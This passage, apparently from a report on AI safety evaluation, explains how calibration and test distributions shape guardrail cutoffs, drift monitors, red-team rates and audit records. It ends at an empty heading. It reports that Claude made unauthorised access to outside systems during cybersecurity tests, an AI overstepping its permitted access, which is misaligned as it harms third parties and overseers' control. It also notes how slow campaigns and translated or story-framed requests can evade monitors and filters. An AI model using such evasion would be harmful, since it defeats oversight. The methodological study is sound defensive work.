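A cutoff can fail even if it raised no false alarms during calibration. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied DonkeyRail, a guardrail meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. It compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent retrieved and raises an alert if they overlap too much. Xiao collected 192 harmless replies and set the cutoff just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed at most three alerts. The top four scores were tied, so none of the replies raised an alert.

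If those 192 replies had been independent draws from the tasks the guardrail would face next, finding no false alarms among them would have limited the false-alarm rate to about 1.6% with 95% confidence. On new harmless tasks, the actual rate was 7.8% for replies by GPT-6 Luna and 35.9% for replies by GPT-6.1 Sol. The stricter standard for alerts also reduced the number of Luna replies the guardrail caught passing on a malicious procedure, from 11 of 19 at the default cutoff to one after calibration.

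In half of the harmless tasks, the agent had to quote a document or reuse a template, so a correct reply overlapped heavily with its source. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary email. Xiao also changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the documents, so we can't tell which change caused the increase.

A detector may check an agent many times during one task, and each check can raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. In one test, Gao accounted for this repetition by setting cutoffs from the highest score across ten attempts at each task. But the calibration and test tasks differed, and cutoffs intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0%.

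### The conformal guarantee

*Conformal calibration* is a version of the quantile method with a mathematical guarantee. Bista and colleagues applied it to their phishing filters. For a new input *x* and *n* harmless calibration inputs with scores *s*₁, …, *sₙ*, the filter calculates

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is at most α. With 199 calibration inputs and a 5% budget, it flags a new input that ranks among the top ten of the 200 scores.

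The guarantee requires the new harmless input and the calibration inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new input is then equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this chance. The guarantee holds for any score distribution, even if the detector is poor. But with fewer than 99 calibration inputs, *p*(*x*) can't be as low as 1%, so a filter with a 1% budget would never flag anything.

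The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Gao uses a stricter rule that keeps the rate within the chosen limit with 95% confidence. For a 5% limit, the rule needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and with exactly 59 the cutoff is the highest score among them. With 200 cases, only four may score above the cutoff, compared with ten under the ordinary method. One of Gao's tests had 23 independent cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no cutoff.

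The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. With a target of at most 1% false alarms, Bista and colleagues found that an ordinary cutoff for GPT-4o produced 1.5% false alarms and caught 88.7% of phishing and spam. Conformal calibration reduced false alarms to 0.1%, but detection fell to 56.4%. GPT-4o had given only ten different scores, so no cutoff could produce a result between those two.

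Real traffic usually breaks exchangeability to some extent. If the harmless inputs in use differ from the calibration inputs by a total variation distance of ε, the false-alarm rate can be as high as α + ε. Developers rarely know ε in advance, but they can use an observed false-alarm rate to calculate a lower bound on it. MTK's highest false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was 27.2% with a 5% budget, which implies a distance of at least about 0.22 between Dolly and ToxicChat, apart from sampling error.

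Smaller differences between calibration and test data raise the false-alarm rate less. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless emails from one collection and tested it on another, the rate was 2.1% in the worst case. Other conformal guarantees also rely on calibration and test data coming from the same distribution. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers, and found that accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level when the calibration claims came from a different source.

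### Weighting the calibration set

If developers know how their traffic differs from the calibration set, they can weight the calibration inputs by the density ratio. This corrects for *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input stays the same. They look for a cutoff τ that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i>\tau]}{\sum_i w_i}\le\alpha,$$

where *wᵢ* is the density ratio for calibration input *i*. (The full conformal version also includes a weight for the new input.)

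Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration prompts are about everyday subjects and 100 are about sensitive ones (medicine or security). The cutoff flags 1% of the everyday prompts and 41% of the sensitive ones, a total of 50, or 5%. If sensitive prompts make up 40% of harmless traffic, the real false-alarm rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 41%, or 17%. The developer can calculate this rate from the calibration prompts by giving each everyday prompt a weight of 0.67 and each sensitive prompt a weight of 4, and can then raise the cutoff until the weighted rate is 5%.

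In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated them by training a simple model to distinguish the 300 calibration inputs from new ones, using the safety classifier's internal representation of each input. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration input then received the same minimum weight, so the correction did almost nothing. The effective sample size was still close to its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

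Perfect separation can mean that the two groups don't overlap, in which case no weighting can help. It can also happen because almost any two small samples are separable in a representation with thousands of dimensions. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped with one kind of shift. For Llama Guard 3, the share of inputs whose correct label was among those the method allowed rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. But the effective sample size fell to about 20. All of Leong's new inputs were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighting restores a false-alarm rate.

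### Watching for drift

Developers can also monitor the scores and recalibrate when the scores change. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when their distributions differ too much. In testing, it detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect a shift.

But the monitor's own threshold also depends on the calibration data. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

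In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built a monitor that estimates how likely each of a classifier's decisions is to be wrong, without labels for new inputs. They gradually added ten kinds of harmful material to recorded traffic, with ten runs for each kind. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the median share of added material had reached 11.5%, and about 420 added items would already have arrived on their schedule. A campaign that stayed at 1% of traffic might never trigger it. The monitor also raised alarms in 14 of 90 streams with no added material.

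The monitor can also detect a rise in false alarms. When Sandoval and Topcu added harmless items that the classifier blocked, the monitor detected them in every run, at a median share of 5.7%.

An alarm doesn't show what the new cutoff should be, so someone still has to label recent inputs. Sandoval and Topcu used fresh labels to retrain the small models that correct the classifier's decisions. This restored performance to within their tolerance in 79 of 100 cases, typically with 600 labels. After each repair, they added the new kind of material to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. In two sequences of campaigns, that baseline eventually contained so much harmful material that the next campaign raised no alarm.

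### Recalibrating continuously

A detector can instead adjust its own cutoff after every input. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the rule

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where *qₜ* is the cutoff, *eₜ* is 1 if the detector raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, an alarm raises the cutoff by 0.095 and an input without one lowers it by 0.005. One alarm therefore cancels 19 quiet inputs. As long as the cutoff stays within a fixed range, the long-run alarm rate has to be 5%, whatever the inputs are.

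Adjusting the cutoff this way holds the total alarm rate constant, including correct alarms. If attacks grew to 20% of traffic, a detector that flags 5% of inputs would miss at least three quarters of the attacks. A lasting change in the scores also causes only a limited number of extra alarms. If every score rose by 1, Atarmla's formula gives about 1/η, or ten, extra alarms in total before the cutoff had risen by 1 too. If the scores instead rose by 0.0001 per input, the alarm rate would be 5.1% for as long as the rise continued, no matter how high the scores became.

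*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a similar effect in question answering. After a harmful shift in the inputs, a fixed threshold left out the correct answer 48.6% of the time. A method that kept adjusting its threshold left it out 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target. Because the adjusting method kept its error rate steady, monitoring that rate would not have revealed the shift.

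To control false alarms, developers have to set the cutoff using inputs they know to be harmless, and the way they identify these inputs can bias the result. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* leaves conversations flagged as toxic out of its harmless WildChat pool. Such a filter keeps attacks out of the calibration set, but it can also remove harmless prompts that sound alarming, which lowers the cutoff and causes more false alarms in use. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed harmless emails aren't a random sample either, because they come from messages that a filter cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer vouched for.

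## Should a check be tuned to expected use, to the worst case or to a range?

The best choice depends on what people will use the check to decide. Expected use is right for estimating how often users will see failures. The worst case matters more when attackers choose the inputs, though developers have to limit which attacks they count or the check may block nearly everything. A range suits developers who are unsure how people will use the system, but someone still has to choose its centre and width.

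### Expected use

Software reliability engineering has long tested for expected use with an *operational profile*, which lists the operations a system performs and how often users will need each one. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the field's founders, describes a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases. Fax calls made up 17% of the profile, so they got 85 of the cases. The profile is a target distribution, and the testers try to make the probe distribution match it.

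The main argument for tuning a check to expected use is that some faults cause far more failures than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Testers who concentrate on strange inputs may fix the 100 faults that rarely cause failures but miss the one that often does.

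Realistic tests can also catch failures that seem rare. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) mentions the software fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. The fault had more than a 1% chance of causing a failure on any given mission, so about 300 realistic test runs would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

The result also applies to a particular group of users. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied operational profiles to language models. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. People whose questions resemble the first test 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time should therefore see a success rate of about 84%. People with the opposite mix should see about 62%, so an average over both groups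 would not describe either group accurately.

One objection to tuning a check to expected use is that rare catastrophes hardly appear in an operational profile. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of code that handles hardware failures and corrupted data. This code may be unusually faulty, but realistic tests rarely run it because the system itself rarely does.

Defenders of the method reply that testers can set stricter targets for dangerous operations and test them more often than users run them. Musa adjusts his test frequencies for critical operations, and importance sampling can correct the estimate afterwards. It can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Kim and colleagues calculate that plain sampling takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%. But testers have to know, or find out, where the danger is. Poore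 and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, recommend profile-based testing when budgets are tight, but also say that critical, rarely used features need special attention.

A claim about rare failures also needs a very accurate profile. Suppose testers leave out a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000 real prompts and always causes a failure. If they estimated a failure rate of one in 1,000, the true rate is only 1% higher, but if they estimated one in a million, the true rate is 11 times their estimate.

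Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. Zhao says that reliability claims don't replace separate arguments about safety and security. A company deciding whether its chatbot could help someone build a weapon therefore needs more than a test of expected use.

### The worst case

An operational profile describes what people usually ask, but attackers look for requests that get past the check. Suppose a jailbreak appears in one of every 10 million ordinary messages, so it has almost no effect on the average failure rate. If someone posts it online, thousands of people may send it the next day, and the old average will not predict the damage.

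In *robust optimisation*, the designer specifies which inputs could occur, but not how often, and picks the decision whose worst result is least bad. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this avoids the need for exact probabilities, but warn that it can be too conservative because it treats every input in the set alike and considers only the worst.

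Planning for the worst case can raise the average cost, as a purchasing example in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows. A buyer pays 1 for each unit ordered and 20 for each unit short, and demand lies between 0 and 1. A buyer who plans for the worst case always orders 1. If demand is 0.1 on 99 days out of 100 and 1 on the other day, this costs 1 a day, while ordering 0.1 costs 0.28 a day on average.

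A safety check has a similar problem when harmful and harmless requests look alike. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about overdoses, so a check that has to stop every poisoner must also block every nurse who asks that question.

Developers don't know the worst input to a large model, so they tune a worst-case check to the worst input they have found. How strict the check is therefore depends partly on the skill and budget of the people who searched, just as the success rates in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest depended on who took part.

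Developers can at least partly answer both objections by specifying how many tries the attacker gets, which tools are available and what the attacker knows, then searching for the worst result within those limits. Poore and Trammell suggest separate models of normal, hazardous and malicious use, so testers don't have to mix attacks and ordinary requests in one average. But the choice of limits also affects how strict the check is.

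### A range of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* lies between the other two approaches. The designer chooses a reference distribution *P*₀, often from past data, and guards against every distribution within a distance ρ of it, called the *radius*. The objective is

$$\min_t\ \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(t,x)],$$

where *t* is a setting such as a cutoff, ℓ(*t*, *x*) is the loss on input *x*, and *D* measures the distance between distributions. For each setting, the designer finds the distribution in the range with the highest average loss, then picks the setting for which that loss is lowest. A radius of zero gives expected use, and a large enough radius gives the worst case. In the purchasing example, a radius of 1 allows every possible distribution of demand.

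The table uses the chatbot that fails on 20% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary prompts. In the reference distribution, 0.5% of prompts are attacks. The table measures distance from this distribution by total variation. In the second column, only the share of attacks can change, while in the third, the inputs can change in any way.

| Radius | Highest failure rate if only the share of attacks changes | Highest failure rate if anything can change |
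| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

With a release limit of 2%, the chatbot passes up to a radius of about 9% under the first rule but only 1.8% under the second. If 5% of the reference prompts were attacks, the radius under the first rule would fall to about 4.5%. The designer no longer has to pick one target distribution, but their choice of reference, radius and permitted changes still determines how strict the check is.

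A wider range isn't necessarily more useful. When anything can change, the worst-case failure rate is the ordinary rate plus the radius, so the system with the lower ordinary rate also has the lower worst-case rate, whatever the radius. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a related result about training. For a common family of distance measures, robust training produced a classifier that just fitted the training distribution, partly because the range of distributions was too wide.

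A narrower range can change the decision. Suppose a second chatbot fails on 5% of attacks and 0.3% of ordinary prompts. It fails more often than the first at the reference mix (0.32% against 0.20%). But if only the share of attacks can change and the radius is 5%, its highest failure rate is lower (0.56% against 1.2%).

Kuhn and colleagues explain that designers can shrink the radius as they collect more data, so that the method eventually optimises for the true distribution. This works only if the data come from the population that will use the system. Otherwise, more data narrows the range around the wrong distribution. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that a wrong reference distribution can also make the radius meaningless as a level of confidence.

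Training may not deliver the chosen robustness. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) trains classifiers to withstand changes in how common each class is. The gap between training and test performance grew with the radius, which sets how large a change the training guards against. Even on the training data, the radius didn't match the robustness the model achieved.

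Instead of fixing the radius in advance, one can start from the worst acceptable performance and estimate the smallest shift that would push performance below it, as Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) do in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. The chatbot's 9% and 1.8% are figures of this kind. Readers can then judge whether such a shift is likely. The answer still depends on the reference and on which changes count, and Namkoong and colleagues show that stability against large losses of performance is statistically harder to estimate.

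Developers can also put a range directly on the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system in which three models read web pages about chemical hazards and vote on the answer. If 20% of the substances had only one hazard statement, the estimated failure rate was between 3.6% and 6.2%. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the estimate to between 2.9% and 6.7%. The estimate was still useful with this fairly broad range of use, and most of its uncertainty came from limited testing of the models. But Tunctürk and colleagues chose the range as an illustration, and real use might fall outside it.

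### No prior is cautious about everything

A distribution can be cautious for one question and optimistic for another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues demonstrate this with self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They use a *prior*, which is chosen before road testing and is a distribution over possible failure rates rather than inputs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. This belief doesn't specify how to distribute the other 10% of the probability. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that fits the belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. The assessor would then need 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With only 10% initial confidence, the assessor would need 476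 million miles. A standard method that uses no prior requires 275 million, so the conservative method can require more or less testing than the standard one, depending on the initial confidence.

Those miles count fully only for the roads where the car drove them. After moving the car to a second city, the company would need another 19 million fatality-free miles there if it were 99% confident that the car would be at least as safe as before, and 170 million if it were only 80% confident.

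The least favourable prior also depends on what the assessor wants to know. The table uses the formulas from Zhao and colleagues for a car that has driven 10 million miles without a fatality, again with 90% initial confidence. The two rows differ in where the remaining 10% of the probability lies.

| Fatality rate given the remaining 10% | Confidence that the car is at least as safe as humans | Expected deaths per billion miles |
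| --- | --- | --- |
| Just above the human rate, one per 92 million miles | **91%** | 1.1 |
| About one per 10 million miles | 96% | **4.0** |

The bold figures are the cautious answers. For confidence, the least favourable rate is just above the human one, because that rate is the hardest to rule out with clean miles. For expected deaths, the least favourable rate is higher, because it would lead to more deaths but could still produce 10 million clean miles by luck.

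An assessor who used the second prior for the first question would approve the car at 95% confidence after 10 million miles instead of 69 million. Using the first prior for the second question would underestimate expected deaths by a factor of nearly four. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic. This is because the correct prior for each question gives the worst possible answer, so any other prior that fits the same belief can only give an equal or more favourable one.

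### Which way harder sampling moves a check

Probe distributions also have different effects depending on what developers use them for.

| What the developers change | What happens to the check |
| --- | --- |
| Harder attack prompts in a red-team test | The reported failure rate rises, so a fixed release limit is harder to meet |
| Harder harmless examples in a calibration set | The cutoff rises, so the classifier is laxer |
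| More unfamiliar actions in a safety critic's penalty | The critic blocks more of those actions but can be laxer about familiar ones |

Recalibrating on real users' prompts usually lowered detection. In the three-action example, uniform sampling blocked the jump but made the short step look safer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem for rewards, where their method may overestimate the value of actions that are common in the record.

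In a published result, it can be difficult to tell the effect of harder attack prompts from that of harder calibration examples. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for everyday harmless prompts, 1 for alarming harmless prompts and 3 for attacks. A cutoff that flags 5% of the everyday prompts catches 91% of the attacks. One team resets the cutoff to flag 5% of the alarming prompts instead, and detection falls to 64%. Another team keeps the original cutoff but tests on harder attacks, centred on 2, and also reports 64%.

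Both teams used harder data and got the same number, but only the first changed its detector. That detector now misses 36% of the original attacks, while the second team's still misses 9%. But the first team gets fewer false alarms on everyday prompts, 0.4% instead of 5%, which may be a good trade if attacks are rare.

Harder sampling does not always make a system safer, even when it is meant to make the check stricter. For example, labelling every sampled state unsafe made the swimming robot break its speed limit more often.

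## How can the choice of distribution be recorded so that outsiders can check it?

Developers can let outsiders check the choice by publishing a short record of which population their claim covers, how they drew the inputs, and how the result changes under other distributions. Outsiders also need a way to test the record, because a company can describe its sample accurately and still have picked one that makes its product look good.

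Without a record of the chosen distribution, even careful researchers may be unable to repeat a test. The paper that introduced the jailbreak detector MTK describes setting the cutoff on part of a ToxicChat validation set. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released code for language models leaves that step out, so they had to build the closest approximation they could from ToxicChat.

### What the record should contain

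The record should start with the claim and the population it covers, followed by the source and date of the inputs and what the developers left out. It should also include the sample size and identify any near copies among the inputs. For example, the published SAA jailbreak prompts all make the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests to test whether detection carried over.

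The record should also include the source of the labels. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that the labels didn't reliably indicate actionable harm. They therefore describe their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

For a red-team rate, the record should give the goals, success criteria and conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, along with the number of tries per goal and the rule for combining them. It should also list the tested system's settings, such as its standing instructions and how randomly it picks words. A precise record can still describe a useless test. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which anyone could repeat without learning anything about safety.

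If the check uses a cutoff, the record should state the cutoff's value and identify the data used to set it. If the developers weighted the inputs, they should publish the weights or the rule behind them. They should also report results for each subgroup and under at least two other plausible distributions, so that readers with different traffic can find the results that best match it.

For a check trained on sampled actions, such as a robot's safety critic, the record should also include the sampler, the number of samples per state and the penalty weight, including whether the program adjusted that weight during training. One line in such a record would have prevented the mismatch between the published formula for conservative Q-learning and the later version by Kang and colleagues. Results under other distributions take more work to produce for this kind of check, because the developers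 have to retrain the critic for each one.

### A record for an invented prompt filter

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its public chatbot and will keep the filter only if it blocks at most 8% of harmless prompts. "Sensitive" prompts are those about medicine, law or security.

| Entry | What the company writes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The filter blocks at most 8% of harmless English prompts to the public chatbot, January to March 2027 |
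| Source of test prompts | Random draw from November 2026 traffic |
| Exclusions | Prompts with attached files and prompts from users who decline research use, together 12% of harmless traffic |
| Labels | Two reviewers who couldn't see the filter's scores, with a third for disagreements |
| Sample, weights, tries | 500 harmless prompts, equal weights, one try each |
| Cutoff | 0.93, the score that 50 of 1,000 harmless October prompts exceeded |
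| False alarms | 25 of 500, or 5% (95% interval 3.4% to 7.3%) |
| False alarms by subject | Everyday: 8 of 400 (2%). Sensitive: 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Attacks caught, one try each | Direct requests: 92 of 100. Requests told as stories: 61 of 100. Translated requests: 48 of 100 |
| Other distributions | Exam season, 30% sensitive: 6.5% false alarms. A hospital's staff, 60% sensitive: 11% |
| Implied cost of a miss | About 49 false alarms (25 to 97) |
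| Recalibrate when | 37 or more of 500 newly labelled harmless prompts raise alarms in a month, or sensitive subjects pass 30% of harmless traffic |

The filter passes on the company's own traffic, since even the top of the interval is below 8%. It would fail at the hospital, where the figure is 11%. The company got that figure by reweighting the same 500 prompts, with a weight of 0.5 for everyday prompts and 3 for sensitive ones. This reduces the effective sample size to 250, so the 11% is less certain than the 5%. The company also had to assume that a nurse's sensitive questions resemble those of the general public, which they may not.

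Reviewers labelled 400 prompts near the cutoff, the method described earlier for checks with an unknown training mix. They found eight harmful ones, or 49 harmless prompts for each harmful one. The cutoff therefore implies that a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms. A company that thinks a miss is far worse than that should lower the cutoff.

The recalibration rule detects large changes and is rarely triggered by chance. If the true false-alarm rate stays at 5%, 37 or more alarms will occur in only about 1% of months. If the rate rises to 8%, the rule will detect the change in about 71% of months, and at 10%, in about 98%. Two reviewers who each spend a minute on every prompt would need about 17 hours a month in total.

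The attack results cover a single try at each request, so they don't support any claim about an attacker who keeps rewording.

### Rerunning the check on the auditor's sample

An auditor who only reads the record has to trust the company's draw. A stronger audit repeats the test on inputs that the auditor picks:

1. The company freezes the filter and its cutoff, and gives the auditor a copy or supervised access.
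2. The company lists every prompt that falls under the claim, by identification number. The auditor compares the length of the list with a separate count, such as billing records.
3. The auditor picks 500 harmless prompts at random, using a random seed that the company couldn't have known when it made the list.
4. The auditor's reviewers label the prompts without seeing the filter's scores. If a prompt turns out to be harmful, they replace it with the next one drawn.
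5. The auditor runs the filter and compares the results with the record, subgroup by subgroup.

Suppose the auditor finds 45 false alarms, or 9%, where the company found 25. Two samples drawn honestly from the same traffic would differ this much only about 1% of the time. A larger share of sensitive prompts in the auditor's sample, say 110 instead of 100, would explain little of the excess, because at the company's own rates that mix would produce about 27 alarms. The company's reviewers may have labelled borderline prompts as harmful and dropped them, for example, or the traffic may have changed since November.

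The list in the second step deserves the most attention, because a random draw cannot pick an input that the list leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that had this kind of gap. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident.

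Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The mistake had been in deciding which transcripts to include, and it was discovered because an outsider needed the data.

Auditors can also bring their own inputs. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. This stops developers from training on the test data, but the auditor then chooses the probe distribution, so the auditor also needs to publish a record of that choice.

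### How far the inputs must move before the verdict changes

An auditor with no access to traffic can still test the verdict from the published subgroup results. If the filter flags a share *r*_E of everyday prompts and *r*_S of sensitive ones, and the limit is *L*, the verdict changes when the sensitive share reaches

$$s^{*}=\frac{L-r_E}{r_S-r_E}=\frac{8\%-2\%}{17\%-2\%}=40\%.$$

The sensitive share was 20% in the test, so it would have to double. The auditor then allows for sampling error, because the 17% comes from only 100 prompts and has a 95% interval of about 11% to 25%. If the true figure is 25%, the verdict changes when sensitive prompts reach only about 26% of traffic.

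The auditor then compares these figures with past ones. If the sensitive share ranged from 15% to 30% over the past year, 40% looks unlikely but 26% doesn't. The company should label more sensitive prompts before anyone relies on the verdict in exam season.

Outsiders can test the exclusions in the same way. The company left out 12% of harmless traffic, and the filter would have to flag 30% of those prompts for the overall rate to reach 8% (0.88 × 5% + 0.12 × 30% = 8%). It might well flag prompts with attached files that often, and a small labelled sample would show whether it does.

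All this assumes that prompts within each group stay the same. If any kind of change is possible, replacing 3% of harmless traffic with prompts that the filter always flags would bring the rate to 8%. The auditor should report both distances, which are 20 percentage points if only the mix changes and 3 if any change is allowed.

The method works for sampled actions too. In the earlier example with a short step, a long step and a jump, uniform sampling made the critic block the jump, and sampling from the current policy made it block the long step. If the designers mix the two samplers, the critic starts to block the long step once the policy supplies more than 52% of the draws, and stops blocking the jump above 79%. Between those shares, it blocks both. An even mix, as in conservative Q-learning, allows the long step with an estimate of 0.098, just below the threshold of 0.10. A reader who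 saw only the verdict could not tell that it was so close.

### Fixing the distribution in advance

Companies have good reasons to prefer test inputs that give good results, because a low false-alarm rate helps to sell a filter and a low failure rate helps to justify a release. In the invented record, the company could have excluded sensitive subjects as "specialist use" and reported 2%. A company that wants to advertise a high detection rate can instead set the cutoff on easy harmless prompts. None of this requires dishonesty, since a team that tries several reasonable test sets may find the most favourable one the most convincing.

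Reporting only the best result from several test sets can mislead even if the sets are equally difficult. Suppose a filter flags 8% of harmless prompts on average and passes a test if it flags 30 or fewer out of 500. It will pass a single test about 5% of the time. If the team runs five independent tests and reports the best, the filter will pass about 25% of the time.

Kaur compares AI testing with early drug approvals, which treated an absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, medicine moved to trials that register their plans in advance and have enough patients to support the claim. A company could follow similar steps:

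1. Write down the population, the rule for drawing inputs, the exclusions, the judge, the number of tries and the result that would count as a pass.
2. Calculate the sample size needed for the claim.
3. Deposit the plan with an outsider, or publish its *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a company can keep the plan secret and still prove later that it didn't alter it.
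4. Draw the inputs after the deposit, with a random seed from a public source such as a lottery.
5. Report every planned result, and label any extra analysis as unplanned.

For the second step, Kaur gives a formula for tests in which the team hopes to find no failures. To reduce the odds of a higher failure rate *p*_u, relative to a lower one *p*_s, to a fraction τ of what they were, the team needs

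$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\bigl[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\bigr]}.$$

If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds. The team also has to keep the judge fixed, because both rates depend on it.

The plan should also name the two failure rates being compared, because a company that chose them after testing could present the same result as good or bad news. Suppose a system fails once in 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. If they are 1% and 0.5%, it divides those odds by nearly seven, because a system that failed 1% of the time would usually have failed more than once.

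Registering a plan doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy distribution, and a team that has tested many earlier versions of its filter will know which prompts the filter handles well. Someone outside the team should therefore approve the target distribution, or at least choose one of the alternatives. Plans also go out of date. If a new jailbreak spreads the week after the plan is deposited, the company should test on it and report the result in addition to the planned tests, without dropping any of them.

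### Privacy, secret prompts and attackers

People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, so a company can't just publish 500 of their prompts. Auditors can instead work on the company's machines and take away only counts. The company can merge very small subgroups, because their counts might reveal something about one person. Leaving out users who don't allow their data to be used for research protects them but changes the distribution, so the record gives the size of the exclusion.

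Secret test prompts, like Gray Swan's, are hard for outsiders to check. A company can make this easier by publishing the hash of the test set now, letting an auditor read the prompts in confidence, and releasing the prompts once a new set replaces them.

Attackers could learn from the attack results in the invented record that translating a request gets it past the filter about half the time. If the company published only the average, 67%, and gave the breakdown to auditors and large customers, everyone else who relies on the filter would be unaware of this weakness, though a determined attacker could find it in an afternoon. The company has a stronger case for keeping the exact cutoff and the prompts that worked secret, because publishing those would save attackers more effort.

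### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires test data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This is the Act's closest rule on the choice of distribution. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and document their methods, criteria and results for regulators. The Act doesn't require results under other distributions, and the public has no general right to see the documents.

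The voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, asks signatories to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and regulators can ask for more. Regulators can spot an absurd test from five samples, but they learn little about the mix of prompts. If 20% of a test's prompts were sensitive, five random samples would include no sensitive prompts about a third of the time.

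US guidance is voluntary and has mostly covered what models can do rather than how safely they behave. NIST accepted comments until March 31, 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models. Under the draft, evaluators would define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them, according to comments from Princeton researchers, who urged NIST to extend the draft to reliability. An evaluator who followed those two steps would at least have to state the purpose of a test.

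A companion document from NIST examines the gap between a benchmark's questions and the wider set of questions they represent. It fits a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, separating the difficulty of individual questions from other sources of variation. This gives a better estimate of the uncertainty, but it can't show whether the benchmark's questions resemble the ones people ask.

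The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-team testing or how to interpret results, the two areas where the choice of distribution causes the most confusion. For now, readers depend on what companies choose to disclose. The OpenAI system cards that add a forecast for ordinary use include more than a bare score, but much less than the record described above.

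### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

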